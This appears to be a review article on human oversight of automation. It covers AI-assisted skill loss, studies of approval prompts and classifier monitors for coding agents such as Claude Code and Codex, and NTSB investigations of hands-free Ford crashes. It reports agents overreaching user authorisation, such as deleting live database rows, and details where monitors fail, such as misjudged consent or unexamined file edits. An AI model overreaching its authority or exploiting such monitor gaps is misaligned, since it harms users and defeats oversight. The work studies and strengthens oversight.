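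*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower growth in skill. This pattern did not appear among users who had been on teams for two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The study's interpretation is that contests without AI select people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. If so, two programmers could submit equally good AI-assisted work but differ greatly in what they can do without AI.

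Some training with AI appears to improve unaided skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. Six doctors are too few to rule out ordinary differences in talent. But an AI that points to a growth while the trainee is looking at it gives immediate feedback, whereas an assistant that writes a whole program deprives the learner of practice in writing it.

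### From lost skill to missed errors

None of these studies followed people over time and measured both their unaided skill and how many of an AI's errors they caught. The case that AI use weakens oversight therefore rests on two separate findings, that some people do worse unaided after using AI and that people with less skill catch fewer errors, as in Dissanayake's study of programmers. Both are plausible, but the evidence on experienced workers is mixed, and the comparisons between skilled and unskilled reviewers are not experiments.

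Even a real loss of skill could be hard to see in ordinary results. Suppose an AI marks 80% of growths, and a doctor who finds 70% unaided also finds 70% of those the AI misses. Together they find 94%. If both of the doctor's rates fall to 60%, they still find 92% together, but the doctor now overlooks a third more of the growths the AI misses.

Doctors may catch fewer of the growths an AI misses than their unaided skill would suggest, because those growths may also be hard for people to see and because doctors may search less carefully while the AI is on. A test of unaided skill would not detect either problem, and neither would records of how much people use AI and how much they produce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records capture the use of existing skills far better than the formation of new ones.

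### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was regular hands-on work, and aviation regulators give similar advice. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, in ordinary flights. It listed workload and altitude among the factors to consider when deciding when to fly manually. The recommendation was not based on a trial of how much practice pilots need.

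The studies of pilots give some guidance on what to practise. Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the pilot is still following the display's guidance. Pilots in their study who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

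Employers can also discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand in normal service because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Most participants thought simulator training alone was insufficient, though this is an opinion and not a measured result.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic procedures without AI after it was introduced. This gave them a lot of unaided practice, but if the AI caused the fall in detection, the practice did not prevent it. Practice may do little for someone whose problem is reduced attention, unless it includes feedback on what they missed.

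*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* tested a more deliberate mix of guided and unguided practice. Trainees learned robot-assisted suturing with an AI that displayed an expert's movements, and three of their sessions had no guidance. These trainees did better than the control group in the unguided sessions and on six key measures in the final assessment. But the study did not compare them with trainees who had guidance every time, so the unguided sessions may have measured the trainees' skill without helping to build it.

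None of these studies randomly assigned people to different amounts of unaided practice, a comparison employers would need to decide how often staff should work without AI. A hospital could assign some doctors to work without AI one day a week, others one day a month and others not at all, and tell half of each group afterwards which growths they had missed. Testing everyone on the same recordings after a year would show how much practice is needed to preserve unaided skill, and whether feedback matters more than the number of days.

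## Usage data and a planted-error test from a coding agent

Studies of coding agents can measure oversight more directly than studies of unaided skill, because the software records every approval and researchers can plant a dangerous command in an ordinary session. In August 2026, Anthropic published both kinds of evidence about its coding agent, Claude Code.

### How the agent asks permission

Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in manual mode it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can tell it not to ask again about similar commands, write "allow rules" that let certain commands run without a prompt, or start a session in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

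Approval prompts often give users little information about what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, which the user would have to open and read. Weak review by users contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts did not make clear what a command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

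Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with Reviewers A and B, the approval rate doesn't show how carefully users check, and Anthropic accepts that most of the commands were probably safe. The rate also leaves out prompts that users had switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. About half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. An employer that relies on manual approval therefore needs to check its programmers' settings as well as their approvals.

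### One dangerous command per session

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it.

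Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a separate AI model that reviews actions in place of the user in auto mode. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
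| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier approved it, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the classifier to a human reviewer would raise the catch rate by 76 percentage points, while adding the human to the classifier would raise it by 0.6 points. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a person would have to answer about 17,500 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier would have allowed. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 24 hours of work. That much work could be justified to save a company's only copy of its customer records, but not to prevent an hour's repair.

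The testers blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Some commands are probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place, although they might check less if they knew software was checking too.

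Anthropic gives no false-rejection rate for the classifier in the tester study, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own agents. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

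In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they could in principle catch this kind of error more easily than a classifier. The testers lacked this advantage because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they wanted.

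### How much is fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so the later figure may also include more careless testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position.

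Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small share of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. Keeping testers as alert as they were at the start would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Most misses must have had other causes, such as the rarity of dangerous commands, low stakes, poor understanding of the commands or habits testers brought with them. Showing fewer prompts would not by itself remove these causes.

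### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had little reason to protect the code, because it wasn't theirs and a mistake had no consequences for them. They also lacked knowledge that would help a programmer at work, such as which database holds real customers' records. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a programmer working alone. On balance, a programmer who reads prompts attentively on a familiar project would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but we can't tell from the study how many more.

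An independent experiment suggests that the setting matters a great deal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

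Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, so participants didn't have to interpret a command. But overreaching actions were also much more common, and participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire. The task also differed. Approving unrequested travel insurance for $12 is not always a mistake, because the user might want it. The two studies therefore show that people don't always approve nearly every action, but not how much plain language helps.

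Anthropic ran its own study and then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. The classifier is also more convenient for users. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

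No independent group appears to have repeated the tester study. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that people stop reading prompts, but pointed out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had already tested an earlier version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The classifier failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. One reason they gave was that it did not examine edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. The 81% applies to unusually difficult requests, so it does not contradict Anthropic's lower figures, but it shows how much a classifier's catch rate depends on the test cases.

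### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

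These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in 24 sessions of each. If the safety system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if auto mode sessions ran longer and so contained more minor events that trigger a flag. But longer sessions also give an agent more opportunity to do serious harm, so the bias could run in either direction.

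Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because they include more dangerous work. A fairer comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count harm across all sessions.

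Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice makes sense if someone who decides to check a few important commands is much more careful than a tester answering a stream of prompts. But manual mode replaces the classifier with a person, who would have to catch more than 89% of dangerous commands like those in the test to do better. Using both would be safer. If a careful reviewer stopped half of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%, a much larger gain than the testers provided.

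### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Someone who has turned off approval prompts can still supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found signs that users move to this kind of supervision as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with about 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

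Anthropic concludes that experienced users don't necessarily give up oversight. They approve fewer individual actions, but monitor the work and step in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading, that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, which is a large relative increase but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted.

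Interruptions are also a poor measure of caught errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because their tasks are harder. Their turns may also last longer, which would give them more time to interrupt each one.

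Some experienced users don't watch their agents continuously. An engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He also described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. Reviewing the finished code in the morning can catch a bug, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting data at 3 a.m. Parasuraman's experiments on divided attention suggest that people running several agents will miss more than people watching one.

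Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its tester study supports that view, but the February data don't show that monitoring works better, since Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed after they stopped approving individual actions.

### Other companies on approval fatigue

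Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at OpenAI, the maker of the coding agent Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They argue that frequent prompts harm security because frustrated users give the agent full access, write rules that allow too much or approve commands they don't fully understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python".

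OpenAI also uses an automated reviewer. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can access, and needs approval to act outside it. In an illustrative example from the company's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so manual approval would have required 720 prompts. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of the rejected cases and asked the user about the other 3. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went too far. But Trębacz and colleagues report no catch rate for people on the same cases, so their results don't show how much oversight the company gained or lost by reducing 720 human decisions to 3.

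When NIST, the US standards agency, consulted on the security of AI agents, Microsoft argued that people should review only uncertain or high-impact actions, and Perplexity, like Anthropic, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. The companies' agreement makes it likely that approval fatigue is common, but it is weaker evidence for their solutions, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all pointed to their own products that reduce the number of approvals.

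### Fewer, larger decisions

People who won't read hundreds of commands might still read one plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or because it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for. Command rejections are ambiguous too. If one command in 100 were dangerous and users stopped 13.6% of those, the dangerous commands they stopped would make up less than a twentieth of all rejected commands.

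*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that users get the most useful information when they approve plans or file edits. For most other requests, they see only a raw command on a single line. Users may therefore judge plans better because plans are easier to understand, rather than because there are fewer to review. If so, describing each command's effects in plain language might also improve command review.

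There is still a good argument for asking fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose, using Anthropic's figures, that a reviewer stops 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. An agent takes 1,000 actions, including 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the software asks about every action, the reviewer stops about 0.6 of the dangerous ones on average. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, which include 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops about 1.4. This more than doubles the catches, but most of the dangerous actions still get through unless something else stops them.

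Yan's experiment provides no evidence that fewer prompts alone make people more careful. In one version, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% among people who answered all 18 prompts. In another version, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This reduced the prompts to 10.9 on average, but participants blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had set four-fifths of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

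These results may not apply to long sessions, since 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the version with rules, so the comparison was not fully random. But the experiment suggests that setting a general policy is not the same as making a firm decision, because an "ask" rule postpones the decision until a moment when the user may want to get on with the task.

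Reviewing a plan can reveal how harmless steps add up to harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a single action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Copying customer records into a folder may be fine, and so may publishing the folder, but doing both leaks the records. A good plan would show both steps together. But if the plan lists only "publish the project folder" and the agent later decides to copy the records there, reviewing the plan won't reveal the leak.

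Users therefore need some way to check the work after they approve the plan. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted checkpoints along the way. They found checking every step excessive, but disliked confirming only at the end, when an early mistake could mean redoing everything after it. What users see at a checkpoint also matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects, and a redesigned display helped them find errors faster.

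Checkpoints should come before actions that can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible. A user could then approve the plan, leave routine commands to a classifier, and decide personally whether the agent may delete the only copy of a file or send a message to a customer. The prompt would have to name the file or show the message, because a user who sees only a command may not realise that they should stop it.

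## Crash investigations of partly automated cars

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2, after a scale from SAE International, a standards body. The system doesn't ask the driver to approve its actions, and a car at highway speed couldn't wait for an answer as a coding agent can before it deletes a file. Drivers have to notice hazards themselves, perhaps within a few seconds, after many miles in which the car needed no help.

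In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night on US highways and killed three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), is unusually informative about oversight because a camera in each car recorded where the driver was looking.

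### How a car checks that its driver is watching

Some cars infer attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving, so it uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen, and counts only looks at the windscreen as looks at the road. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car shows a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings escalate, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or stops.

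In the cars that crashed, looking forward for at least 0.2 seconds normally restarted the five-second timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, despite looking away 96% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet each time the driver looked away.

The camera also can't show whether a driver has taken in what is ahead, just as a log of approvals can't show whether a programmer read the commands. Ford didn't design the camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

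### San Antonio: a driver rated attentive

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, and neither its driver nor the car itself braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before the crash.

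The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The camera recorded these looks in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver watched the road for a total of 1 second, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (The NTSB gives the total as 0.4 seconds in one passage, but its breakdown adds up to 1 second.) The monitoring system still rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum in design guidelines from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety. The danger came from repeating these looks with hardly any time watching the road in between.

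The driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in his line of sight. He presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. The warning apparently made him look up without making him notice the Honda.

A driver can easily miss a stopped car in a short glance, because from a distance it looks much like a moving one. A driver has to watch it grow larger to realise how fast the gap is closing. Light traffic also gave this driver little reason to expect an obstacle. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief clips of driving and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. Baggage screeners likewise miss more targets when targets are rare.

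The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It said contributing factors included the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk.

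The evidence for overreliance is indirect. The Ford's driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown that he understood BlueCruise, so ignorance of his duty to watch the road doesn't explain his behaviour. But people also stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars. Investigators couldn't check whether automation made him look away more, because the camera system stores data only when BlueCruise is on and so had no record of his glances while he drove manually. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and later declined an interview with the NTSB.

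Road studies of many drivers, cited by the NTSB, make the explanation more plausible. Drivers used their phones and other devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, when partial automation was on than when they drove themselves.

### Philadelphia: looking forward, probably at a phone

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. Both of those drivers died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

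The camera system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen.

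The driver was also drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A later blood sample contained the active ingredient of cannabis, though its effect on her driving is uncertain.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, and distracted, probably by the phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Her speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

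In this crash, it is even harder to say how much overreliance contributed. Drunk drivers also crash cars without automation, and crashes involving alcohol accounted for 30–32% of US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023. The NTSB inferred overreliance partly from a warning 26 seconds before the crash and partly from the position of the driver's phone, which let her use it without setting off another warning. But people may also hold a phone there to keep the road in view, and investigators could not interview her or establish how well she knew BlueCruise.

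Speed alone might have been enough to cause the crash. Because the road curved, the Elantra could have been visible for only about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford also blocked the view for part of that time, before the Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to react, but that doesn't mean a sober, attentive driver at 72 mph would have avoided the crash.

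### Which design choices mattered?

The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. This option did not contribute to either crash. Emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the detection confidence was too low to trigger the brakes.

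The criticism of Ford's speed control is more relevant. The Mach-E had a form of cruise control that follows the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit. It was evidently off in Philadelphia, since the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most it would have allowed there. At 65 mph, the driver would have had at most about 5.5 seconds to see the Elantra instead of 5. Requiring drivers to use the speed control would therefore have achieved little unless Ford also reduced the 20 mph allowance.

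Ford made another choice that bears more directly on calibrated trust. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford explained that sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary vehicles, and that needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. In signal detection theory's terms, Ford raised the threshold for braking, which reduced false alarms but left the driver to respond to more real obstacles.

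That may be a reasonable trade-off, but drivers need to know about it, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Someone who had used the system for thousands of miles behind moving traffic could correctly judge it reliable in that situation but wrongly expect it to stop for a parked car. Their trust would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity.

Better emergency braking might save more lives than better monitoring. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites a study in which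 the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher impact speed and under 1% at the lower. Emergency braking, like the classifier that checks a coding agent's commands, doesn't depend on an attentive person.

### Recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new cars to count repeated short glances away from the road, recognise when drivers are looking at a phone in their line of sight to the road, and time its warnings to keep glances away short. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to allow less speeding, taking account of traffic and the complexity of the road.

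The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also asked NHTSA to make these cars record how the system was working before a crash and notify the manufacturer afterwards, and recommended that the Department of Transportation write general design guidelines. The NTSB can't enforce any of these recommendations. It had already called for driver monitoring standards in 2020, and NHTSA has continued its research but set none.

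Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter tests. Its requirements for a top score address the weaknesses in both crashes.

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted if they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
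| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Even this might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. None of the driver's last three looks at the screen lasted three seconds, so only the cumulative rule could have applied. The data don't show whether he had looked at the road for two seconds at some point in the previous half-minute, which would determine whether it did. He had also just received a warning, which didn't hold his attention.

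Frequent warnings may also become routine. In a road study cited by the NTSB, drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The NTSB therefore prefers automation designed to keep drivers involved. For example, a system that shares the steering with the driver keeps the car less precisely centred but improves the driver's engagement. The small deviations remind drivers that they need to help steer, though they make the ride somewhat less comfortable. Shared steering works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it would not help in BlueCruise's hands-free mode.

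Ford's advertising may encourage the opposite expectation. Fortune (2026) describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

In a statement to CarPro, a car website, Ford said that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. It promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". In San Antonio, however, the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda, and police found no signs of intoxication in the man supervising BlueCruise. The absence of defects is also a limited defence, because the NTSB mainly criticised how Ford designed the system to work. Even when it works as designed, a timer that restarts after 0.2 seconds can fail to keep a driver's attention on the road.

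BlueCruise arguably compared well with its competitors. The NTSB praised Ford for limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for monitoring drivers with a camera rather than by steering force alone. The trade publication CBT News reports that the board concluded that even an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, and that NHTSA has three investigations of the system pending.

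### A finding with a history

In all its earlier investigations of crashes involving partial automation, the NTSB included inattention or distraction from overreliance among the probable causes. In the first fatal crash of this kind that it investigated, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on.

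A similar failure occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber was developing the car's system to drive without human help, and the employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if it failed, was looking at her phone. In 2019 the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the employee's failure to watch the road, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Unlike Ford's customers, she was being paid to monitor the car, so making supervision someone's job doesn't ensure that they do it.

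### Do these systems reduce crashes?

Partial automation could still make driving safer overall if it prevents more crashes than inattention causes. The NTSB report's main evidence is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. She compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjustment for differences such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, whereas other research shows that collision warnings and emergency braking reduce crashes.

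The study does not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous, and it could have missed a modest effect in either direction. It compared cars with and without the system, regardless of whether drivers were using it. Suppose the system is on during driving that would normally produce 10% of a car's crashes. Halving the risk during that time would reduce total crashes by 5%, and doubling it would raise them by 10%. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, so the study can't show how safe newer hands-free systems are.

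Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford 35. These counts are weak evidence of which system is safer, because manufacturers don't have to report how many miles people drive with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB recommended collecting this mileage.

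The counts also depend on how manufacturers find out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted. Ford, whose data programmes did not transmit whether airbags had deployed, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. A manufacturer that collects less information can therefore appear to have a safer product.

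### What two crashes can't establish

Crash investigations reconstruct a failure in more detail than surveys or fleet studies do. But investigators choose cases where something went wrong, so they don't see how many drivers looked away just as often and arrived safely, or how many noticed a stationary car in time and braked.

Investigators can't tell from crash reports alone how much distraction raises the risk of a crash. They also need to know how often drivers are distracted while using the system. Suppose the driver was distracted in 80% of crashes with the system on. If drivers using the system are distracted 20% of the time, distraction raises the risk of a crash 16-fold. If they are distracted 80% of the time, it doesn't raise the risk.

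Knowing the outcome can also make an ambiguous detail look like a cause. In a photograph taken two seconds before impact, the San Antonio driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye is half open, which might suggest that he was falling asleep. But the gaze record shows he was looking at the screen at that moment, so he may only have been looking down, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. In Philadelphia, alcohol, a phone, speed and overreliance could all have contributed, and no investigation of a single crash can measure how much each one did.

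Knowing that a car was partly automated can mislead people about why it crashed. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a system that drivers must supervise despite its name, crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This finding comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, which supported what county police had already found, according to McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026). It doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, but it does mean the crash was not simply a case of a complacent driver failing to step in.

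Such a crash could still enter NHTSA's database, because the 30-second rule covers systems that the driver has just overridden. To measure supervision, manufacturers would have to record successful interventions as well as crashes. If cars logged each time they approached a stationary vehicle without slowing, and whether the driver braked in time, researchers could calculate a catch rate. They could then compare this rate across monitoring systems to find out whether requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets helps drivers notice what is ahead.

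## Evidence on vendors' incentives

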